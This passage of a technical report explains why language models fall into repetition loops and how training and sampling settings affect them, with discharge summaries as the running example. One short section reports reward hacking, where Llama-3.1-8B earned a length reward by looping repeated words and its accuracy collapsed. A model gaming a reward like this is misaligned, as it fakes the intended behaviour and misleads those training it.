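| Qwen3 | 8 | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| | 14 | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| | 32 | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Repeated statements were less common in larger models in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Repeated digits did not show the same decline, and in Qwen3 they were more common in larger models. Qwen3's combined total hides these opposite trends because it stays between 27% and 31% across sizes. The difference between the families is also larger than the difference between sizes, so a hospital can't judge a model's risk from its parameter count alone.

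Repeated digits mostly came from calculations that contain long regular stretches, such as a string of zeros. Laboratory tables and medication lists have some of the same regularity, but the study did not include them. Two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on about 5 to 7% of the tasks. Nearly all of those loops were repeated digits, and repeated statements appeared in at most 0.3% of answers.

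### How much each copy adds

Whatever causes the first repeat, the text now contains two copies of a phrase, and the next prediction depends on both. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by giving a Transformer with 750 million parameters the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recording the probability of every token in each copy. In their example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

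A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it reached a ceiling. This happened even with the random strings, which the model could not have learned as phrases. For sentences that were probable from the start, the probability rose faster and reached a high ceiling after only a few repetitions. Greedy decoding produces such sentences because it always picks the most probable token.

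Small increases in each token's probability compound over a phrase. As an invented example, suppose the INR phrase is six tokens long. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the chance of drawing another complete copy is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each has a probability of 0.99, the chance is about 94%. A stock instruction that appears in many discharge summaries would probably have high token probabilities from the start, so it would need few copies before another became nearly certain.

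Later studies found the same growth in newer models. Pipis and colleagues followed two looping answers and saw the probability of the model's top choice climb towards 1 once the final loop had begun. Duan and colleagues found a similar jump in certainty at the start of a loop. The effect also occurs in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

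However, the effect of repetition depends on where the next copy would appear. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports what happens when a word appears many times in a row. Directly after the block, the probability of another copy rose with the number of copies and leveled off at around 20. One clause later, in all 13 models tested, the probability rose at first and then fell as the number of copies grew. Self-reinforcement therefore seems strongest where the next copy would immediately follow the last one, so it explains loops better than it explains statements that return a page later. But a block of identical words is very different from a clinical note, so the result doesn't show how a sentence in the hospital course affects the discharge instructions.

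Repeated text can also trap a model that would not have started the loop. In one of the contest problems, Pipis and colleagues let the teacher model take over the student's answer at two points. When it took over where the student first reached a contradiction, the teacher found the mistake every time and reached the correct answer. When it took over later, inside the student's final loop, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck. This is a small test, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on a stronger model to finish a weaker model's repetitive draft.

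A model needs very little exposure to learn this behavior. In the first version of the puzzle, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that went back and forth between the start and the hub. After this training, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

### How an induction head copies the INR line

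Part of the growth comes from a useful copying mechanism. A Transformer contains many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Olsson and colleagues identified a type called the induction head. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes it as two heads working together to complete a pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the two heads make B more likely.

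Suppose a Transformer has written the INR phrase once and started it again, so the text ends in "Please have your". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token.

1. The first head has already labeled every position with the token before it. The position of "INR" in the first copy therefore carries the label "your".
2. The current token is "your". The second head compares it with the labels and finds the match at "INR".
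3. The second head reads the token at that position and raises the score of "INR" as the next token.
4. If the decoding rule picks "INR", the same steps now find "checked", and then "on".

Another part of the note may contain "your primary care doctor", which adds a competing match for "your" and raises the score of "primary". After one copy of the INR phrase, the two matches are balanced. After six copies, six matches favor "INR" and one favors "primary". This example is simplified, since real attention heads also use context and position, but it shows how each copy could make the next more likely.

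The INR loop came from a Mamba model, which has no attention heads in its standard design, so it must have copied the phrase through its compressed summary of the text. Induction heads are therefore only one way to sustain a loop.

The same copying is essential in a discharge summary. If a drug name takes four tokens, the model has to produce them in the right order each time, and it does this partly by matching the earlier mention. Switching off induction heads altogether might stop some loops but also garble the medication list.

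In long texts, a model's attention can narrow to little except the repeated phrase. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that some attention heads became fixed on a short stretch at the end of the text, after which the variety of the output dropped suddenly and stayed low. Smaller models collapsed earlier and more often. Some software makes this worse by discarding stored information about tokens that receive little attention, which saves memory. It can then keep the repeated phrase and drop other material, which in a hospital system could include the patient's notes. When the researchers instead removed the repeated stretch from the model's memory, the share of looping outputs in their tests fell by more than 90 percentage points, which is good evidence that the repeated text itself keeps a loop going.

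### Several causes inside the model

Two identical loops can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and decoded greedily. The continuation became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then presented each repeated passage twice in a new prompt, which induced the model to copy it. The output was the same in both conditions, so any internal difference had to come from how the loop began.

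In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle, whereas in loops induced by the prompt, the probability started low and rose steeply. Some attention heads contributed to only one kind of loop. Two others contributed to both, but in natural loops their effect didn't jump until the text contained two identical copies, and it faded afterwards. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins for some other reason and then triggers the copying mechanism. This fits the distinction between how a loop starts and how it grows, although the fading suggests that the copying heads don't sustain the loop alone.

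Other researchers have studied smaller parts of the models. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, and compared internal activity before and after the repeated phrase appeared a second time. They found that the neurons (individual units of a network) linked to repetition were spread across many layers. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) studied features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Switching certain features on made three models repeat themselves, and switching them off reduced repetition. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose the features using a cutoff set by human judgment.

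Lazaridis and colleagues changed the models permanently. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, reversing the effect of one neuron stopped the loops on the prompts they had used to find that neuron. The 31-billion-parameter model required changes to 1,062 neurons. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of looping outputs across four models fell from 46 of 384 to 12. But when the researchers repeated their search on other looping texts, the layer with the strongest signal never matched the one they had chosen. For one model, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the selected ones. They conclude that they have not found a universal circuit for loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), similarly describes repetition as the joint product of attention heads, neurons and features.

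### Where a discharge summary could start to loop

These findings suggest that models are prone to repetition in parts of discharge summaries, though nobody has tested this. Dua and colleagues found that the earlier notes supported fewer than one in five of the facts in physicians' summaries. Follow-up plans are especially likely to depend on decisions made on the day of discharge. The model therefore has little source material for a heading such as "Follow-up", but its training makes it likely to write several lines of instructions there.

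Greedy decoding could cause the INR phrase to repeat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "checked on" a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to dates and 0.3 to starting a new instruction. If the notes don't contain the date and 14 dates seem equally plausible, each gets 0.05. As in the puzzle with five paths, greedy decoding picks the single most probable option, so it starts a new instruction even though a date is more likely overall. The most probable instruction may be the stock phrase the model has just written, and after a copy or two, self-reinforcement keeps it repeating.

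There is evidence against overstating this. The two models that Dua and colleagues tested mostly left out information they could not find, and did not fill the gaps with repeats. Yue and colleagues' original Mamba2 model also repeated laboratory results and a stent description, so loops aren't confined to follow-up plans.

An experiment could test whether missing information starts loops. Researchers would take several hundred admissions whose notes contain the follow-up details and prepare three versions of each set of notes: one complete, one without the follow-up details, and one missing an equal amount of unrelated text. The same model would draft a summary from each version with greedy decoding. If missing information starts loops, summaries drafted from the second version should contain more of them than the others, mainly under the follow-up heading. Half the drafts should put that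 heading first, because its usual place near the end of a long text could otherwise explain the result.

A fourth version could replace the missing details with the sentence "No follow-up date recorded." If loops then became rare, hospitals would have a simple remedy, since their software could insert that sentence before the model starts writing. The researchers should also save the probability of each token. If many dates have similarly low probabilities when the first repeat begins, that would support the uncertainty account. If the repeated phrase is already highly probable at that point, its familiarity from training would be the more likely cause.

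## What training data and fine-tuning contribute

A language model learns from its training text which words tend to recur. People often repeat short phrases, and a model could learn this pattern and exaggerate it. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) proposes this explanation and argues that it underlies most other explanations. The opposing view is that repetition comes from mechanisms inside the trained network, such as induction heads. The difference matters to hospitals because they can choose the records they use for fine-tuning but usually can't redesign the model.

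### Ordinary repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues studied GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019, using five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court documents, PubMed papers and scientific preprints. They scored each text by its rep-2, the share of two-word runs that repeat an earlier one. They sorted each collection by this score, cut it into six parts of equal length and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on the more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, amplifying the repetition in their training text more than tenfold.

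But sorting texts by repetition also sorts them by other properties. The most repetitive Wikipedia articles may be lists or sports statistics, which differ from other articles in more than their rep-2. So the researchers ran a second experiment that changed the training but used the same text. They randomly chose 60% of the repeated word runs and hid every occurrence of them from the model's attention during training, so that the model couldn't use an earlier copy to predict a later one. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of random words hidden.

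The table shows the share of four-word sequences in the models' output that repeated an earlier one. Each model continued a text from its first 32 tokens with greedy decoding.

| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated runs hidden | Human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.6% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Court documents | 42.2% | 27.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Web pages | 67.9% | 52.3% | 11.1% | 0.6% |

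This is the best evidence that learning from repeated text contributes to loops. But the experiment left the training text unchanged and only kept the model from using earlier copies of repeated text during training. Induction heads work by using such copies, so the result supports the network explanation almost as well as the data explanation.

The treatment also made the models worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 22.0 to 28.3 on Wikipedia. To see why, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of", and a quarter were specific to the article's topic. Hiding the earlier mention noticeably reduced an ordinary GPT-2's confidence in the topic words but had little effect on the others. In a discharge summary, the topic words would include drug names and diagnoses,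 so a clinical model trained this way might misspell drug names more often, even if it looped less.

Li and colleagues also claim that rival remedies work because they happen to penalize repeated words. One such remedy, from Fu and colleagues, merges word pairs that many other words lead into. Merging only the pairs that also repeated within a sentence worked equally well, though it covered 8.1% of all words instead of 31.1%, while merging the same number of random pairs didn't help. Li and colleagues' test of ScaleGrad, a training method that favors words not yet in the text, is less convincing. Applying it only to repeated words cut the repetition rate on Wikipedia from 32.6% to 6.9%, but applying it to an equally large random selection of earlier words still cut the rate to 10.9%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on targeting repeated words.

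The fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant one for hospitals. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of instructions and answers. Alpaca had a rep-2 of 5.5%, and the set they built from Wikipedia had 10.3%. The model's output had a rep-2 of 47.8% before fine-tuning, 15.1% after training on Alpaca, 54.1% after training on the Wikipedia set and 41.6% after training on a mixture of the two. Alpaca's answers also differ from Wikipedia articles in length and purpose, so repetition in the training data may not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital can calculate the rep-2 of its own discharge summaries in minutes, and a high score would be a reason to test a model fine-tuned on them especially carefully for loops.

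### Duplicate documents and the ability to copy

Training data can also contain the same document many times over. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small portion that they repeated. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size. Repeating the data fewer times, or many more times, did less damage. The researchers suspect that the damage is worst when the model can memorize the duplicates, but only by using much of its capacity.

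Duplicated training data did the most harm to models' ability to copy text. In one test, models had to predict the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* several times in a row. A model normally predicts each copy better than the last, which is the self-reinforcement behind loops. In the worst-affected models, extra copies didn't improve prediction. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, some models copied only as well as models a third their size, although their general performance fell no more than if they had lost 15% of their parameters.

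The effect of repetition in training data depends on its kind. Phrases that recur within a text give a model practice in copying, while duplicate documents can weaken its ability to copy. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models predict text and did not count loops in generated text, so their results don't show that duplicates prevent loops. Even if duplicates did prevent loops, a model that copies badly would be a poor choice for a medication list.

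### Different behavior after the same training text

If training text alone determined how models repeat themselves, models trained on the same text should repeat themselves in similar ways. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* compared 17 existing models in September 2026. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens, one pair per run, and repeatedly added the most probable next token based on only the last two tokens. The test counted how many runs ended with a single token repeating forever.

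Seven of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and were close enough in size to compare. In the smaller group, with roughly 125 to 170 million parameters, 43% of runs ended this way for Pythia, 5% for GPT-Neo and none for RWKV or Mamba. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both Transformers, so the broad type of network doesn't explain the difference between them. Larger Pythia and GPT-Neo models differed in the same way. Most of these models drifted toward the same token, a line break, but Pythia tended to keep repeating it while GPT-Neo went on to other tokens. The training text may therefore influence which token a model drifts toward, while something else determines whether it gets stuck.

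The test also included a Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Its rate was 43%, compared with 46% for the ordinary model of the same size. This is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter, because the model went through the smaller dataset about one and a half times and so still saw some text more than once.

The study reports several limits. It compares finished models, which also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and order of data, so it can't refute an experiment that changed the training directly. Its measure is also very far from ordinary use, because the models could see only two tokens. When they could see 16, the rate dropped to zero in four of the six models tested. Nobody has established how the measure relates to repetition in generated text. Mamba scored almost zero on it, yet the related Mamba2 models that Yue and colleagues tested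 looped on clinical text.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Training text supplies the examples of repetition, and a model's design and training affect how strongly it learns to copy them. No study described here measures how much each contributes, in clinical notes or any other text.

### Copied notes and stock phrases

Clinical records contain a lot of repetition because clinicians copy text from earlier notes into new ones, a practice called copy-forward. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) summarizes the best-known measurement, in which Wrenn and colleagues compared 1,670 hospital notes line by line. On average, 78% of the text in sign-out notes, which residents use to hand over patients, repeated text in other notes on the same patient. The figure was 54% for progress notes, which record how a patient is doing during the stay.

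In their own data from people with chronic kidney disease, Cohen and colleagues found that 29% of the words in one note matched a sequence in another note on the same patient, compared with 2.9% for notes on different patients. The patients shared a disease, so the researchers attribute the difference mainly to copying. They left out notes based on fixed templates, which they call "redundant by construction", so the records as a whole contained more repetition.

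Later notes were also highly redundant. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) used software to look for sentences that added nothing new to the records of 500 transplant patients. These made up 68% of the sentences in hospital notes and 61% in outpatient notes. The three studies define redundancy differently, so their percentages don't show a trend.

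All these figures describe repetition between notes, whereas Li and colleagues studied repetition within a text. Whether copy-forward matters for loops may therefore depend on how developers assemble their training examples. If an example contains every note from a stay, ten copies of a paragraph appear in one long text, and training on all of it repeatedly trains the model to copy. If an example contains only the discharge summary, the copies in other notes have no direct effect. MIMIC-IV-Note holds discharge summaries and radiology reports but no sign-out or progress notes, so a model that Yue and colleagues fine-tuned on it didn't learn repetition during fine-tuning from the notes behind the 78% and 54% figures. It could still have learned repetition from medication lists, templates and, because the collection averages 2.3 summaries per patient, text that clinicians carried over from one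 admission to the next.

Coded records, which list diagnoses, tests and prescriptions as a sequence of codes, are repetitive too. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) found that runs of codes recurred more often in the records of half a million patients than runs of words did in Wikipedia articles. One reason is that hospitals enter the same diagnosis again at each visit for billing. Models that predicted outcomes from these codes did worse on patients with more repetitive records. These models didn't write text, so the study doesn't show whether repetitive records cause loops, but it suggests that repetition is a general property of health records.

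Fine-tuned medical models can also overuse phrases from their training data. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, examined generated summaries of medical literature reviews. Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of the summaries, and some were up to 500 times as frequent as in the training summaries. Up to 90% of the long recurring phrases also appeared in the training summaries, while almost none came from the studies being summarized.

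This is stock phrasing across many documents, and it doesn't show that any single summary looped. It can still mislead readers, because one of the recurring phrases, "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", is a medical conclusion. A discharge summary model could similarly learn to write "Follow up with your primary care doctor in one week" for nearly everyone, including patients who need an appointment in two days.

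### Could missing dates have caused the INR loop?

The INR line stopped where a date belonged, and the model that wrote it had trained on records with the dates removed. In MIMIC-IV-Note, three underscores replace each identifying detail. The documentation by Johnson and colleagues doesn't mention dates separately, but it cites the Safe Harbor provision of US privacy law, which requires the removal of dates tied to a patient, apart from the year. An instruction in the training data would therefore probably have read "Please have your INR checked on ___". The tables of coded data in MIMIC-IV instead contain dates and times shifted randomly into the future, according to PhysioNet, the site that distributes the database, so those dates are false but still look like dates.

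One possible explanation for the loop is that Yue and colleagues removed the underscores before training. The training text would then have run directly from "checked on" into the next sentence, and a model that wrote "Please" after "checked on" would have been accurately reproducing the pattern in its damaged examples. Self-reinforcement could then have kept the repetition going. The printed draft contains no underscores, which fits this explanation, but they could also have disappeared when the researchers prepared the paper.

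If the underscores that replaced dates were still in the training text, the model would have learned that three underscores nearly always follow "checked on" and given them a high probability. That contradicts the idea that the probability was split among many equally likely dates, leaving a new instruction as the most likely continuation. The missing date and the loop would then be separate faults. The blanks could still have contributed to the loop, though more weakly, by making different instructions more alike. For example, "on May 3" and "on May 10" both become "on ___", which adds repetition to the training text.

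Two results also suggest that missing dates don't play a large role in the looping. BioMamba was trained on the same records and didn't loop for this patient, and the original Mamba2 repeated itself without any clinical fine-tuning. None of the studies described here tests whether missing dates contribute to repetition, so this remains a hypothesis.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether deleted blanks cause loops. They could fine-tune the same model on three versions of the same summaries: one with the underscores, one with the blanks deleted, and one with plausible invented dates that stay consistent within each summary. They would then count loops that begin where a date belongs separately from loops that begin elsewhere. If deleted blanks cause loops, the model trained on them should loop most often where a date is missing, but about as often as the others elsewhere. A positive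 result would matter to any hospital that uses a model trained on MIMIC-IV, but less to one that trains a model on its own records with the real dates in place.

### Removing duplicates and penalizing repeats

The simplest remedy is deduplication, which Cohen and colleagues tested on clinical notes in two ways. They either kept only each patient's last note or used short fingerprints of the text to find and remove redundant notes. Fingerprinting gave significantly better results when software searched the notes for common phrases and topics. Neither task involved writing text, and the Pythia comparison gives little reason to expect deduplication to stop loops. Removing redundant notes also doesn't address repetition within a single discharge summary.

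Other remedies change what the model learns from each example. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues added a second loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), which grows when the model gives a high probability to words it should avoid. As *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) sets it out, the unlikelihood loss at position t is:

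L_UL = −Σ log(1 − p(c | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)), summed over every token c in C_t

C_t is the set of tokens that have already appeared, except for the correct next token. A token in this set adds 0.69 to the penalty, L_UL, if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The total loss is L_MLE + αL_UL, where L_MLE is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The best value of α depends on the task and the data, according to *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023).

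The exception for the correct token protects some legitimate repetition. Suppose a training summary contains "Lisinopril 10 mg PO DAILY" and then "Atorvastatin 40 mg PO DAILY". When the model predicts the second "DAILY", the penalty doesn't apply because that token is correct. At the previous step, where "PO" is correct, the penalty applies to any probability the model gives "DAILY".

A second version of the method is riskier for clinical text. The model writes its own continuation, and training then penalizes every token in it that belongs to a repeated n-gram. The continuation has no correct answer to compare with, so training penalizes a second "mg PO DAILY" even when it belongs there. Training alternates between this penalty and the ordinary loss, which may repair some of the damage, but a medication list would be an obvious place to look for errors.

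Xu, Liu and colleagues, who measured how each copy raises the probability of the next, designed their remedy to avoid this problem. Their method, DITTO, takes a random sentence from the training text and repeats it until it fills the model's input. In these artificial loops, training pushes the probability of each token below its value in the previous copy:

L = −log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|)

DITTO's loss is zero when a token's probability in the nth copy, pₙ, equals λ times its probability in the previous copy, pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next, so a loop would weaken with every repetition. The model also continues normal training on real text, where a repeated "mg PO DAILY" still counts as a good example. For discharge summaries, this makes DITTO more attractive in principle than a penalty on every earlier word.

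The token-level unlikelihood loss and DITTO both did less well when other researchers tested them. On Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues found that the unlikelihood loss reduced the share of repeated four-word runs from 32.6% to 22.9%, while DITTO reduced it only to 28.3%. Hiding repeated runs reduced the share to 2.1%, but accuracy in predicting real text fell more.

### Retraining the point where a loop begins

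Newer methods concentrate on the start of the loop, where the model still has other plausible tokens to choose from. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes a method called Antidoom for models that reason at length. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers prompts likely to cause loops, at a low temperature, and software collects the answers in which a passage repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters.
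2. The software finds the first token of the first repeat. In the INR draft, this would be the second "Please".
3. It selects up to 20 alternatives from the tokens that the model itself considered probable at that position.
4. Further training makes the alternatives more probable than the rejected token, while holding the rest of the distribution close to its original values.

On an early version of Liquid AI's own 2.6-billion-parameter model, the share of answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. On Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Scores on mathematics and coding tests also rose, because the models now reached answers where they had previously looped. Liquid AI warns that training for too long can create new loops, and that a second round may be necessary because other tokens start to trigger loops after the first.

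Antidoom should be affordable for a hospital with some technical staff. Collecting the examples took about an hour on eight large graphics processors, and training took one or two hours on one. But the method would need changes for clinical text, because it discards alternatives that are very short or contain no letters or digits. In the INR draft, the model should have written a date, and this filter could remove both the three underscores that stand for a date in MIMIC and the first digit of a real date.

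*FOCUS & RePAIR* addresses loops in pruned models, which a hospital might use because they need less memory. In the study's first test, where models continued Wikipedia texts, pruning made repetition much worse. Under greedy decoding, an intact Llama model produced mostly repetitive text in 26.6% of cases, compared with about 63% after pruning and fine-tuning. With top-p sampling, the rate rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15%. Standard accuracy measures can miss this side effect, so a hospital that switches to a smaller version of the same model should test it for repetition again.

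After pruning, developers usually retrain the smaller model to reproduce the original's probabilities, in a process called distillation. FOCUS changes this step so that the pruned model matches the original's confident predictions more closely and gives less probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the original. RePAIR trains the pruned model on pairs of continuations that start from the same point, just before a loop. In each pair, the pruned model wrote the looping continuation and the original model wrote the good one. Training continues until the good continuation is more probable than the looping one by a set margin, and about 4,000 pairs were enough for this training.

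The researchers also retested the unlikelihood loss and DITTO on pruned models. The table shows the share of outputs with heavy repetition under top-p sampling at 0.9. The first two models continued Wikipedia articles, and the third followed instructions.

| Training after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 7.3% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| With unlikelihood loss | 5.4% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
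| With DITTO | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

The unlikelihood loss helped one model and seems to have made the other two slightly worse. FOCUS and RePAIR together nearly eliminated the problem in all three, although the first model's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1. These rates come from random sampling, so they don't show how often the repaired models would loop under greedy decoding, which clinical studies often use.

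RePAIR's definition of heavy repetition is another problem. It treats a text as a bad example if a single run of 4 to 16 tokens accounts for more than 30% of it. A medication list in which nearly every line ends in "mg PO DAILY" could exceed that limit and still be correct. If a developer applied the same rule to discharge summaries, RePAIR could train the model to avoid correct medication lists.

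### Remedies tried on medical text

*Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can create loops. The researchers wanted models to answer easy questions briefly and reason longer about hard ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favors those with the highest reward. Their method, AdaThink-Med, rewards short correct answers to easy questions. It also rewards longer reasoning when the model gets a hard question wrong, in the hope that the model will explore more possibilities.

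Llama-3.1-8B found an easier way to collect that reward, which was to write the same words again and again. The researchers therefore added a penalty for repeated n-grams to the reward. The results are averages over six sets of medical questions:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for length | 56.7% | 410 |
| AdaThink-Med with repetition penalty | 55.6% | 64 |
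| AdaThink-Med without repetition penalty | 13.3% | 1,024 |

Without the penalty, the model filled its token limit with loops. The penalty applied only during training, so this result doesn't show what would happen if a hospital penalized repetition while a model writes a note. Qwen2.5-7B didn't need the penalty under the same reward, and Rui and colleagues don't know why. Similar training again led to loops in one family of models but not in another. Rewarding correct answers isn't enough to stop loops, since it barely changed the number of unfinished answers in *MamaReason*.

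Rui and colleagues also tested AdaThink-Med on a task closer to writing clinical notes. Models read the records of 796 real stroke patients and wrote a diagnosis and a treatment plan for each. Three clinicians rated these without knowing which model had written them. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, AdaThink-Med reduced redundancy from 68.7% to 18.6% in the diagnoses and from 75.1% to 24.3% in the treatment plans, and accuracy rose slightly in both. But redundancy here meant any content that wasn't clinically essential, so the improvement may reflect shorter explanations rather than less repetition.

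The studies described here tested only two training changes on discharge summaries: ordinary fine-tuning, which had mixed results, and additional biomedical training. None of the studies applied the unlikelihood loss, DITTO, Antidoom, FOCUS or RePAIR to clinical notes.

Antidoom and RePAIR would be the easiest to adapt, because a hospital could choose the examples they learn from. Clinicians could mark the second copy of an instruction as an error and a correct list with many "PO DAILY" entries as acceptable. The examples should also include lists in which the same drug appears twice, since a rule based only on the amount of repeated text would probably miss a single duplicate line.

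## Why sampling settings can keep a loop from ending

An operator can change a model's temperature or top-p setting in seconds, without retraining it. These settings influence whether a loop starts and whether it can end. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculated a model's chance of getting out of a loop under different sampling rules, assuming it had already repeated a span of text several times.

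### The chance of one more copy

Nobody can normally calculate what a model will write over hundreds of tokens, because each random draw changes the text on which the next draw depends. A loop is an exception because, while it continues, the text can only be the note so far followed by identical copies of the repeated passage, the last of which may be incomplete. Researchers can write out that text themselves, give it to the model and read off the probability of every token in the loop.

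For a line of 12 tokens, the chance that the model completes another copy is the product of the 12 probabilities:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₂

The chance that the loop continues for several more copies is the product of those copies' Q values. If Q is the same for every copy, the model writes an average of Q/(1 − Q) more copies before it leaves the loop.

| Probability of each token | Chance of another copy | Average number of further copies |
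|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.282 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.886 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 0.988 | 83 |

A small increase in probability, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the loop ten times as long. Real loops may last longer than those in the table, because self-reinforcement tends to raise the probabilities with each copy.

The formula matches what models do. In one check by Chen and Wang, the formula predicted that a loop would survive 78.6% of the time, and the loop survived in 78.9% of actual samples. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) applied the same product to GPT-2 and a small Pythia model. The predictions matched actual samples to within two standard errors in all 48 comparisons.

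*FOCUS & RePAIR* uses similar arithmetic to separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. Halving the risk of entering halves the number of long loops. The risk of staying compounds with every token, so a small reduction has a much larger effect. If each token had a 0.99 probability of continuing the loop, about 30% of loops would last for another ten copies of the 12-token line. At 0.95, only 0.2% would.

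### How top-p removes the way out

Unrestricted sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, so every token keeps some probability and the model always has a chance of leaving the loop. Top-p sampling can remove that chance.

In an invented example, the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.89 and the most likely alternative, the start of a date, has 0.06. With top-p at 0.9, the loop token doesn't reach the threshold alone, so the rule keeps both tokens and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06. After one more repetition, the loop token's probability rises to 0.90, which reaches the threshold, and the rule discards everything else. A rise of one percentage point has cut the chance of leaving the loop at this token from 6% to zero.

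Chen and Wang call this state a lock. They prove that for any top-p threshold between 0.5 and 1, a token locks exactly when its probability reaches the threshold. If all 12 tokens of the line lock and stay locked, the loop continues until the output limit. If each token has a probability of 0.9, unrestricted sampling would produce less than half of another copy on average, while top-p 0.9 would fill the rest of the draft with copies of the line.

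The model can leave a loop if at least one token in it is unlocked. If 11 of 12 tokens are locked and the twelfth has a probability of 0.85 against 0.10 for one alternative, the model writes eight or nine more copies on average before leaving. But the alternative has to survive the top-p cut. *FOCUS & RePAIR* uses the term "escape mass" for the total probability of the surviving tokens that lead out of the loop. If the loop token has a probability of 0.92, raising the correct date's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 leaves the escape mass at zero, because top-p 0.9 discards the date either way.

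Locks also occur in good text. In a correct medication list, a model may give "PO" a 98% probability after "mg", and top-p can harmlessly leave "PO" as the only choice. Locking becomes a problem when it affects every token in a line, including those where a new drug or a date belongs.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and min-p

Because a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, tokens lock sooner if the software applies it before top-p. A token is certain to lock when

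q/(1 − q) ≥ (p/(1 − p))ᵗ

where q is its original probability, p is the top-p threshold and t is a temperature of 1 or less. With p at 0.9 and t at 0.7, the right-hand side is 9 to the power 0.7, or about 4.66, which corresponds to a probability of 0.823.

Suppose the loop token has a probability of 0.823 and a single rival has the remaining 0.177, so the loop token is about 4.65 times as probable. A temperature of 0.7 raises that ratio to the power 1/0.7, which makes it about 9, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 0.9. The loop token needs the highest starting probability to lock when it has only one rival. If several rivals share the remainder, temperature shrinks each of them more, so a token at 0.75 with five rivals at 0.05 each also locks.

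Whether temperature or top-p is applied first depends on the software. Transformers, a widely used programming library, applies temperature first by default. llama.cpp, a program for running models on local computers, applies top-p first by default, so the threshold stays at 0.9 whatever the temperature. Two hospitals using different software could therefore enter the same settings and have different thresholds for locking a loop.

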